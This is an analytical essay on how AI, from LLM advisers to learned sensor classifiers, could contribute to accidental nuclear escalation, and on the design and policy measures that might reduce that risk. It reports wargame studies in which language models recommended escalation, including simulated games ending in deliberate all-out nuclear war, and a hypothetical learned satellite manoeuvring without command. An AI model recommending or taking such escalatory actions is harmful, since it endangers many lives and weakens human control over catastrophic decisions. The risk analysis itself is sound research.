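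Jensen and colleagues partly tested this limitation by adding "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and in 28 of 72 responses on other nuclear subjects. In these 40 responses, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. At least one of two reviewers thought 28 of the 40 proposals were close to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. The fixed list therefore left out some recommendations the models would have made, but it did not consistently push them towards force.

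The benchmark also differs from the case of the Chinese ship in that its descriptions of crises are true by definition and the model only has to choose a response, whereas the description of the ship was wrong. In the benchmark's closest scenarios, the model must choose how strongly a country should intervene against another country's nuclear programme. Every model recommended the middle of three levels of intervention in most of its responses. A model given the false report about the ship might similarly have recommended some kind of action, because nothing in the report's wording would have suggested that it was false.

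If a command used language models at several stages, an error by one could pass undetected through the others. One model might misread a manifest, a second might summarise the resulting report, and a third might propose responses to it. Without the original manifest, the later models would have no way to find the error. To measure this danger, researchers would need to give models incomplete or misleading intelligence with a known correct answer and count the mistakes.

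### From games to real advice

No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will remain in control of that decision. A model is much more likely to affect a crisis by summarising reports or drafting options for a person to choose from.

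The benchmark percentages do not show how often a model would give dangerous advice in a command post. A model there would have its own instructions, documents and search tools, any of which might make it more or less cautious. Officials could also ask it follow-up questions, which a multiple-choice test does not allow. Developers have since released stronger models, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested.

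The benchmark also has no human answers, so it cannot show whether experienced officials would have been more restrained or more consistent than the models. Jensen and colleagues mention one comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, though the simulation had no nuclear options.

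The inconsistency is more likely to carry over to real use than the exact percentages are. Several groups have found it with different models and different kinds of questions, including some based on ordinary opinion surveys. Careful instructions might reduce it, but a military command would have to test its own system to find out.

A chatbot's advice may also reach a leader without passing through any staff. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a letter to President Trump from Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia. They cite reports that in December 2025 Trump spent hours talking to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. If the reports are accurate, the leader of a nuclear-armed state has already consulted a chatbot about a possible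 military operation. Asking whether a missile warning is real would be very different, but a president used to consulting a chatbot might do so again in a crisis, and no analyst would have checked the answer.

### The case for using models to think through a crisis

Language models could also help officials avoid escalation. Military planners normally prepare several courses of action for a leader to compare, but a tired staff may settle on two or three familiar ones. A model can suggest more within seconds. In the "None of the above" test, models proposed compromises that the specialists had left off their list. The models' responses also reflected national policies, and a quarter of those written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

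Inconsistent answers are a serious fault when a staff wants a single recommendation, but they do less harm when it wants to know how a crisis might develop, because they may reveal a possibility that nobody had considered. Planners could run a scenario hundreds of times in peacetime, change one detail at a time and look for moves that often lead to disaster. Given Payne's finding that threats tended to provoke escalation, they could question a plan that depends on the other side giving way, though they would need to compare that finding with what people did in real crises.

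Sankaran's proposed adviser would serve a similar purpose when time is short, by looking for reasons to doubt that an attack is under way. A language model may suit this job better than a classifier trained on past false alarms, because it can draw on general knowledge to suggest causes missing from those records. In the ship case, an officer could have asked a model for innocent explanations of the cargo. Some might have been false, but each would have given the officer something specific to look for in the manifest.

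## How can one state's mishap look like an attack to another?

A mishap that does real damage is harder to resolve than a false alarm about missiles, which ends when none arrive. If a missile crosses a border, or a satellite goes silent after a collision, the affected government knows what happened but has to guess whether anyone intended it. A wrong guess can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which acts or errors that nobody meant as escalation make a conflict grow.

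### Accident or plan?

Physical evidence often does little to distinguish an accident from an attack, because a stray missile and a well-aimed one leave the same crater. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is close to one. Officials then judge what happened mostly by what they already believed about the other country.

The political scientist Robert Jervis suggested that governments tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and disciplined than they are. Officials know that their own government loses messages and that its agencies quarrel, but they usually see only a foreign government's final act, and they look for the plan behind it. In the late 1880s, for example, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders.

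Jervis also noticed that people who mean no harm expect others to realise this. A government that has just had an accident may therefore see no urgent need to explain it. The other side may treat ambiguous evidence as proof of what it already expected. In 1940 the British detected German ships heading towards Norway and thought they were trying to break out into the Atlantic, though their course fitted an invasion of Norway equally well.

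Jervis supported these hypotheses with selected historical examples, which show that such errors happen but not how often. He also accepted that suspicion can be reasonable if trusting an enemy would do more harm than offending a friend. That argument is much weaker when misplaced suspicion could lead to nuclear war.

In Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, the Russian analysts Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov write that politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger of unintended escalation because they firmly believe that any escalation would be deliberate.

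### Sensors with two jobs

Damage to an early-warning satellite is especially alarming because the satellite may serve both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls such overlap "entanglement". According to The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, Acton found that until the mid-1980s American early-warning satellites were used only to detect nuclear-armed missiles. They now also support conventional operations, including defence against conventional missiles.

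Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, explained that if the satellites had only a nuclear role, an enemy's main reason to attack them would be to prepare a nuclear strike. But an enemy in a conventional war might also attack them because American defences were shooting down too many of its conventional missiles. The United States would lose the same satellite in either case, so the purpose of the attack would be ambiguous. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls the second kind an "incidental attack", since the harm to the nuclear command system is a side effect.

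The United States has few satellites for detecting a nuclear attack. Acton wrote in 2018 that it would soon rely on six. General William Shelton, then head of the Air Force's space command, had said in 2014 that losing even one could leave gaps in monitoring for launches. The low-orbit satellites the Pentagon is now building should make a single loss less serious.

In its 2018 nuclear review, the United States threatened to consider nuclear retaliation for a non-nuclear attack on warning or command systems. Acton thought this wildly disproportionate, because destroying a satellite would probably kill nobody. The threat also makes accidents more dangerous, since a collision that looked deliberate could be mistaken for the kind of attack the review described.

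Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, writes that China and Russia already worry about losing their nuclear forces in a first strike, so damage to their sensors could push them to use those forces early. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but it might interpret damage to its satellites as an enemy's attempt to weaken its missile defences before a nuclear attack.

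The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* offers a more reassuring view, noting that countries have struck weapons able to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads without causing a nuclear war. Uncertainty about which warhead a weapon carries may even deter attacks if leaders decide that such targets are too risky. Attacks on warning sensors are a harder test of this view than attacks on aircraft or missiles. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had less reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow than if an American weapon had hit the radar.

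### An accident its owner cannot explain

If a learned model causes an accident, its owner may have no broken part or mistaken order to point to. Shanahan also expects interactions between several systems to produce emergent behaviour, meaning outcomes that nobody programmed. He quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who warned that complex and opaque technologies will produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage".

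After such an accident, an honest government might have to tell its rival that it had ordered nothing and did not yet know what had gone wrong. An aggressor playing for time could send the same message. To prove its claim, the honest government would have to hand over its software and sensor recordings, which would reveal military secrets, and the rival might still suspect tampering. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fabricate audio or video of leaders during a crisis, so the rival might doubt even a genuine apology.

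A model that starts giving strange answers can also look as if it has been hit by a cyberattack. Acton expects that in a crisis a state might blame hackers when part of its nuclear command system fails because of bad design or old components. The operators may be tempted to encourage this explanation if they would otherwise be blamed. A lack of evidence would not rule out an attack, because a skilled intruder might leave very little. Unlike a false alarm about missiles, which has a time limit, a suspicion of hacking can last for weeks.

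People also tend to suspect the enemy they already have in mind. Officers took the solar storm of 1967 for Soviet jamming. Similarly, when American officials discovered a break-in on military networks in February 1998, they connected it with Iraq, which the United States was preparing to bomb. Richard Clarke, who worked at the White House, later said that they had "assumed" Baghdad was responsible. Acton notes that the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

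### When two automated systems react to each other

Automated systems on opposite sides can turn a small mishap into a large one even if each works as its designers intended. Suppose one country's software responds to any rise in the other's military activity with a rise 1.5 times as large, and the second country's software responds with one 0.6 times as large. Each full exchange multiplies a disturbance by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so it dies away. If the second country retrains its model and its response becomes 0.8 times as large, the factor rises to 1.2, and the disturbance grows about sixfold over ten exchanges.

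The second country's software still responds with less than it receives, so its tests would suggest that it was restrained. Only the product of the two countries' response ratios shows that the combination is unstable, and neither country knows the other's ratio.

Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two sellers used programs to price the same biology textbook. One program kept its price just below the other's, while the second kept its price about 27 per cent above the first's. The price passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. Military systems would normally have limits and human supervisors, and no country is known to let software alone change the readiness of its nuclear forces. The danger of this kind of escalation is more immediate for drones, air defences and cyber defences, which may have to react faster than a supervisor can follow.

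The crisis simulation in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) also included accidents. On each turn of its 21 games, two language models each chose a public signal and an action without seeing the other's choice. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure, a garbled message or an unauthorised act. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

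In Business Phoenix's *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?* reports that three games ended in all-out nuclear war. One model chose it deliberately, and in the other two games an accident turned an already extreme action into a full-scale attack. Because Payne set the accident rate and made every accident escalatory, the results don't show how often this would happen in reality. But they suggest that an accident is most dangerous when both sides have already escalated so far that one more step means war.

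### A hypothetical collision, seen from both sides

The following case is invented. Two nuclear-armed countries, North and South, are in a tense dispute over an island. North has a small inspection satellite that steers itself using a learned vision model. South has an early-warning satellite that detects nuclear missiles and also helps it defend against conventional missiles. An unusual reflection confuses North's model.

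| Time | In North | In South |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The inspection satellite fires its thrusters, though nobody has sent a command | The warning satellite goes silent |
| 20 minutes | Engineers find no faulty part and cannot explain the manoeuvre | Tracking data show that North's satellite hit South's |
| 1 hour | Leaders tell South that there has been a malfunction | Leaders cannot tell whether the message is true |
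| 2 hours | Leaders see South's missiles moving and suspect that South is using the accident as a pretext | Commanders move mobile missiles out of their bases in case an attack is coming |
| 3 hours | Commanders put their own forces on alert | Leaders take North's alert as proof of a plan |

Each side's decision is understandable given what it knows. North knows it has not attacked anyone, so South's missile movements seem unprovoked. South knows only that it has lost a warning satellite during a crisis.

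South's analysts could compare the two explanations with Bayes' rule. In a calm year, they might put the chance of a deliberate attack on the satellite in any given week at one in 100,000, and the chance of an accidental collision at one in 2,000. If a collision then happened, it would be 50 times as likely to be an accident as an attack, so the chance that it was an attack would be about 2 per cent.

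During the crisis, the analysts raise the chance of an attack to one in 200 but leave the chance of an accident at one in 2,000. That makes an attack ten times as likely as an accident, so they put its probability at 91 per cent. They have forgotten that a crisis makes accidents more common too, because more satellites are manoeuvring close together and their operators are tired. If the chance of an accident had also risen to one in 200, the probability of an attack would be 50 per cent.

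North's message changes the analysts' estimate only slightly. Suppose North would report a malfunction within an hour in 80 per cent of real accidents, and would make the same claim in 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. The message then lowers the analysts' odds in favour of an attack from ten to one to 7.5 to one, and the probability from 91 to 88 per cent.

North could give South much stronger evidence of an accident than the message did by moving its other inspection satellites away from South's. Suppose a country that had an accident would do this half the time, but an attacker would do it only one time in 20, because the attacker would lose the chance to hit more satellites. The odds of an attack then fall by a factor of ten, and the probability drops to 43 per cent, which is still frightening.

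### Able Archer, November 1983

In early November 1983, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff practised requesting and authorising the use of nuclear weapons. It came two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and shortly before new American missiles were due to arrive in West Germany. The exercise included new message formats and a simulated rise through the alert levels. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads.

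Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, in an operation called RYaN. The KGB told its officers abroad to report signs such as lights burning late in government offices. Some officers did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. Their reports could then seem to confirm Moscow's fears. The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength, but its output could be only as reliable as the judgements people entered into it.

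During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general whom Sankaran cites, saw signs of this and advised against a matching alert. If he had recommended one, each side might have taken the other's precautions as evidence of an attack.

Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. A White House intelligence board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without realising it. Nate Jones, who worked to get many of the American records declassified, also considers the danger serious. Simon Miles, who used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, argues that Soviet intelligence followed the exercise closely and understood that it was one. He also argues that RYaN was still at an early stage. American intelligence analysts had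 likewise concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war.

The evidence for the alert at the air bases is stronger than the evidence for panic in Moscow. Commanders can raise readiness as a precaution even if they think an attack unlikely, so the alert does not prove that they expected one. But Perroots could see only their actions, which would have looked much the same whether they expected an attack or were just being cautious.

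### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews of the Russian warning radars. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than those Norway had launched before, and it climbed to about 1,450 kilometres.

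On radar, the launch resembled a missile from an American submarine. Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles was weaker here, because military planners had long worried that an attacker might explode a single warhead at high altitude to blind the radars before the main attack.

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The radar crews meanwhile tracked the rocket until they could tell it was not heading for Russia. It came down near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

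Podvig doubts the danger of this alarm, as he does the danger in 1983. Yeltsin's statement is weak evidence, because he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had a political reason to show that his forces were alert. Relations with the United States were also fairly good at the time, which made a surprise attack hard to believe.

The mishap was a lost message, not a fault in the rocket. The crews had to interpret a harmless launch without the one fact that explained it. Even a classifier that correctly identified a large rocket could not have supplied that fact.

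### India's missile, March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan's air force said it had tracked the missile from inside India, where it changed course towards the border. The missile flew for less than seven minutes and travelled about 124 kilometres over Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, but damaged some property.

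Pakistan announced the incident the next day. India did not acknowledge it publicly until 11 March, when it expressed regret and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, which India refused. In August the Indian air force dismissed three officers and said they had not followed standard procedures. India's first explanation was therefore incomplete at best, though the launch seems to have been an accident.

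Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. Officials had several reasons to doubt that it was an attack. Only one missile was fired, it hit nothing of military value, and the two countries were not in a crisis.

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days, and India reportedly fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. If the accident had happened that week, Pakistan would have had little reason to think it was accidental. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists the pair among today's high-risk conflicts, partly because rival great powers now back the two countries for the first time.

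### Accidents that did not lead to war

Many accidents worse than the one in 2022 have not led to war. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington blamed a targeting error. Many Chinese officials did not believe this, but China did not respond with force. After the submarine Kursk sank in 2000 with 118 men on board, Russian naval officers blamed a collision with a foreign submarine, but investigators later found that one of the Kursk's own torpedoes had exploded. In 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died, and China released the American crew after 11 days.

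A collision like the hypothetical one happened in 2009, when a dead Russian military satellite destroyed a working American communications satellite. It caused no crisis, but the American satellite was commercial and had no role in missile warning.

These cases are strong evidence that governments do not respond violently to every suspicious accident. In Belgrade, restraint did not even require one side to accept the other's explanation. But leaders had days or weeks to respond, and nobody was expecting a nuclear attack. Cold War proxy wars also never led to a war between the great powers, but Kempkey and colleagues think the risk was continuously high and that leaders controlled it partly because they could communicate and had hours to decide. The researchers expect AI to shorten that time.

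### Do people react more calmly when a machine is involved?

A state may accept the loss of an aircraft more easily if no people are on board. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested the effect of having a crew on board in an experiment described in *Wargame of Drones*.

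In one exercise, 28 people with military experience worked in seven teams, each with 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis between two fictional countries, one of which had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, and three read that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died. All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a retaliatory military strike, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a one in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that read about a crewed aircraft.

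The discussions suggest why. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one called the drone a "mostly disposable asset". The teams still wanted to deter further attacks, but chose measures such as diplomatic protests and shows of force. In a separate survey of 158 American officers, respondents also favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

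The experiment tested a deliberate attack, so it does not show how well officers can recognise an accident. It suggests that a mishap involving only machines would make people less angry, which could give them time to investigate. This would help least with an early-warning satellite, which has no crew but is not disposable.

Drones may also lead to more confrontations. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports Lin-Greenberg's view that leaders are more willing to use force when their own people are not at risk. If drones made incidents three times as common but halved the chance that each one would escalate, the total risk of escalation would still rise by half.

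### Does it help to blame the AI?

A government could say after an accident that its software had acted on its own. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a rival government would respond more mildly to this than to a claim of human error. The closest studies measure how people divide responsibility between a machine and its user.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found that people gave some of the responsibility to a car warning system that used AI but not to a purely mechanical one, although they regarded both as mere tools. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged an AI more severely than its user when the AI had chosen the harmful means. These results suggest that the excuse could work to some extent, at least with people who believe it.

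Rival governments have more reason to be suspicious than the participants in such experiments, because researchers tell participants what the AI did, while a government would have to rely on its opponent's account. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), which is closer to the military setting, studied how a system's autonomy affects how much Americans blame drone operators for mistakes that kill civilians. But it asked Americans about their own country's weapons, and the public of the country that had suffered the mistake might judge it very differently.

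Even a government that believed the incident was an accident might not feel safer. After a human error, the owner can remove the person responsible, as India did in 2022. If a learned model caused the accident, the same model may be running on dozens of other craft, and any of them could repeat the mistake in similar conditions. The rival would then have to choose between waiting while its opponent looked for the cause and disabling the other craft first, which could start the conflict both sides wanted to avoid.

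## What would reduce the danger?

If a rival's software had just caused an accident, a government would feel less pressure to act first if it had more time to check, better evidence, or a credible message from the rival. Engineers can improve the evidence, and leaders can allow more time. Governments can also promise to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions and agree on ways to explain a mishap quickly. Each of these measures would require giving up some speed, secrecy or military advantage.

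### Safer design

The two-sensor rule loses much of its value if one gap in training data can cause the models for both sensors to make the same mistake. To prevent this, the military could have separate teams build the infrared and radar models, with no shared recordings, simulator, labels or starting model. A third team could then test both models on the same unusual simulated events, such as burning satellite debris, and count how often both got the same event wrong. The crew would need to see the two results separately, which Richter and Tom regard as one sign of a safer design.

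Keeping infrared and radar models separate has drawbacks, because recordings are scarce and a model that combines both kinds of data may find a faint missile that neither sensor would reveal alone. Designers could keep much of that benefit by using a combined model to show the crew where to look, without counting its answer as a second source. Even separate teams would both fail to simulate something that no scientist had thought of.

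Engineers can also let a model decline to answer and pass a track to the crew. A common way to decide when it should do so is to give each outcome a cost. Let p be the probability that the track is a real launch, F the cost of a false report, M the cost of dismissing a real launch, and D the cost of making the crew examine the track:

expected cost of reporting a launch = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of dismissing the track = p × M

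Let p be the probability that a track is a real launch, and let D, F and M be the harm from deferring to the crew, from a false alarm and from a missed launch. The model should defer whenever D is lower than both (1 − p)F, the expected harm from reporting a launch, and pM, the expected harm from dismissing the track. If D is 1, F is 100 and M is 1,000, the model reports a launch when p is above 99 per cent, dismisses the track when p is below 0.1 per cent, and passes everything in between to the crew.

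This rule works only if p is right. In the invented version of the 1983 alarm, the classifier gave a sunlit cloud a 99.1 per cent probability of being a launch, so under the rule it would still have reported a launch. The software therefore also needs to decline in some cases regardless of its score, such as when the Sun is at an angle missing from the training records.

A model like this would probably leave the largest share of tracks for the crew to judge during a war. If it left 2 per cent in peacetime, an American crew would have about four a day to examine. If debris and damaged sensors raised that share to 40 per cent during a large attack, the crew could not examine them all in three minutes. Even so, officers who could see that their software was failing would be better off than officers who saw only high scores.

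Marking AI-produced reports would address the weakness in the case of the Chinese ship, where an official format hid a chatbot's mistake. The mark should stay attached when someone copies or reformats the text. It should also identify the original document, such as the ship's cargo manifest, and the person who checked the claim against it. The Defense Innovation Unit already wants its planned software to record its sources. Commanders would soon learn nothing from a bare "produced with AI" label, because it would appear on nearly every report, true or false, but the name of the person who checked the claim would still be useful.

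Before anyone relies on new warning software, the military can run it beside the existing system, using live data but with no connection to commanders. Analysts then examine the cases in which the two systems disagree. If they disagreed on 1 per cent of 6,500 events a month, analysts would have about two cases a day, few enough to check against the raw data. A year-long trial would cover the sunlight conditions of every season, which might expose the kind of lighting problem that misled the Soviet software. It would not reveal errors that both systems made or show how the new software would behave in a war. Even if the trial found no problems, that would be only weak evidence that the rarest failures would not occur.

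Delay also has a drawback if the new software is better. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "trust gaps", periods in which a technology works better than people believe. During a long trial, crews might miss launches that the new software had found. For nuclear warning, this risk seems acceptable because the old system keeps working throughout and the trial would show how large the gap was.

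Crews also need practice with errors that occur when all the equipment is working. One exercise could show them a high-scoring track caused by something outside the training set, and another could show them an attack that the model had labelled as glare. They would have to ask for the raw image and find out what conditions the training data had covered. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little such practice.

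Exercises carry risks of their own. In 1978 and 1979, simulated attacks entered live warning networks, so instructors should use equipment that is not connected to those networks. They would also have to include enough simulated attacks among the false alarms, or crews would learn to dismiss every warning.

### Who would check the software?

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes one plan for organising such tests in its policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. The memo states that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors, so some of the testing would take place after deployment.

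Under the plan, STRATCOM would write a common framework with the military research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains American warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. They would measure how often a model invents information when given data similar to what it would receive in service. They would watch how operators used the model when tired, distracted or under pressure, and test how simulated attacks on the software affected both the model and its operators. DARPA and the AI office would gain seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior officials that approves requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal.

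The tests with tired operators would fill a gap, because the experiments on automation bias used people who had nothing to fear from a wrong answer. The weak point is that STRATCOM's commanders, who want these tools, would help write and apply the tests. An assessor with no stake in the result would be more convincing, though few outsiders have the necessary clearances.

The plan also sets no minimum level of safety for a system. An article in War on the Rocks argues that governments should agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch. Such a limit would force designers to state their assumptions and make it harder to approve a system just because a person supervises it. But nobody could confirm a very low probability by observation, and published estimates of the probability of accidental war vary by factors of hundreds or thousands. A designer could meet the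 limit on paper by choosing favourable inputs.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress's 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. A framework for the whole department may be too broad to account for problems peculiar to nuclear warning, such as the lack of any recording of a real attack.

### More time before a launch

Even with excellent software, an American president would have about seven minutes to decide whether to launch before the first warheads landed. If the United States stopped planning for launch on warning, that deadline would disappear. Leaders could wait until the predicted time of impact, when a false alarm would become clear because no warheads had landed.

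By Barrett and colleagues' formula, about 3 per cent of alarms are still unresolved after 12 minutes, and about one in 5,000 after 30. The exact figures are unreliable, because the formula is a simplification and the hardest alarms may not follow it. Waiting also helps when nobody has anticipated the cause of an alarm, because officers do not have to identify the cause before a deadline.

A president could remove the option to launch on warning from the war plan but leave the missiles ready to fire after an attack. Engineers could change the missiles so that crews would need hours to prepare them, a step called de-alerting. The United States could also retire its silo missiles, as the former defence secretary William Perry has proposed. The Union of Concerned Scientists has campaigned to take American missiles off high alert, and India has supported de-alerting in a UN resolution it has put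 forward since 1998, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

The strongest argument against all of this is that it would weaken deterrence, because an attacker would no longer have to worry about finding the silos empty. Attacking 400 silos with two warheads each would take 800 warheads. Russia has enough, and China may soon. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that China has roughly 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035.

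But an attacker would still have to expect retaliation from submarines. If each American missile carried one warhead, the attacker would also use two warheads to destroy one. The deterrence argument is stronger if the submarines might become vulnerable. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI could help countries find each other's nuclear forces, and that doubts about whether those forces would survive an attack could set off an arms race. A president who shared those doubts would have more reason to keep every option.

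De-alerting could also create a new source of false alarms. If missiles took hours to prepare, a government might begin preparing them in a crisis, and its rival could mistake this for the start of an attack. Removing launch on warning from the war plan avoids that problem because the missiles stay ready. A rival could not verify the change, so it might not trust the new policy. But it also could not count on the missiles still being in their silos when its warheads arrived, which would preserve some deterrence.

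For the United States, the case for waiting is therefore good as long as its submarines are safe. Russia keeps more of its strength on land and is less confident that its forces would survive, so waiting would seem riskier to Moscow. American law is also moving away from this remedy. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes how Congress wrote a minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles into permanent law after years of annual provisions. The minimum does not oblige a president to launch early, but it keeps the missiles that create the pressure to do so. Some earlier annual acts also barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the missiles' alert level.

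### Promises of human control

Most diplomacy on nuclear weapons and AI has focused on the decision to launch. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is political, with no inspections or penalties. It addresses the fear that a state might hand control of its nuclear weapons to a machine, and both governments could accept it easily because neither had said it wanted to do that.

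A year later, the UN General Assembly went further. In its 1 December resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

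The resolution is not legally binding. It passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, gives the following votes and reasons.

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems |
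| Russia | Against | The nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text missed risks outside command systems and differences between states |
| India | Abstained | None reported |

The governments' complaint about missing benefits suggests that they wanted to protect their freedom to use AI in parts of the system other than the launch decision. Their votes do not mean that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Britain and France already had a stated policy of human control, which the resolution noted.

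The United States also objects to international rules on military AI in general. In the same session, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations. The American delegation opposed it, after supporting a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the delegates' warning against "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The vote led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the first such gathering under UN auspices.

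The nuclear states' positions seem to have changed little since then. In October 2026 India told a UN disarmament debate that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in early December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and named early-warning systems as one place where AI could raise the risk. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). The older Non-Proliferation Treaty includes five of the nine, but its review conference ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

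American law takes a similar approach to the Biden–Xi statement. In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter how the military validates command messages. Congress framed the section as a statement of policy, so an official who doubts a particular system has little to enforce.

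A Senate bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to execute a nuclear launch, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. PolicyRisk describes a Senate defence bill that would ban using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

### What the promises leave out

Suppose a classifier mistakes burning debris for warheads. Software merges the error with other data into a single high-confidence warning, and a language model drafts the summary that an officer reads to the president. The president thinks for six minutes and orders a launch. Because a person made the decision, the United States would have kept its promise to China, respected the principle in section 1638, and broken neither of the proposed bans.

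The gap is deliberate, at least in the American law. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning while people keep the final authority. This compromise makes sense if machine learning improves warning, as it may. But it protects the president's authority more than the evidence the president has to rely on.

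AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, but that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) quotes the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto, who said that governments now have to track how complex software behaves as well as interpret other countries' intentions.

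Two existing texts cover more than the launch decision. Britain and France promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", and "informing" should cover a missile warning. The General Assembly's demand applies to whole command systems. But neither text defines what people must do. An officer who glances at a confidence score is involved, and a commander who receives a summary of it may count as exercising oversight. RSIS lists the meaning of human control and oversight among the questions still to be settled.

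A more useful promise would set a standard of evidence. For example, a government could declare that it will not treat an attack as confirmed until people have checked data from two types of sensor whose software shares no model or training data. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recommends smaller steps in this direction, such as publishing definitions of AI terms and a doctrine for AI in nuclear systems, and holding official and unofficial talks between the nuclear powers.

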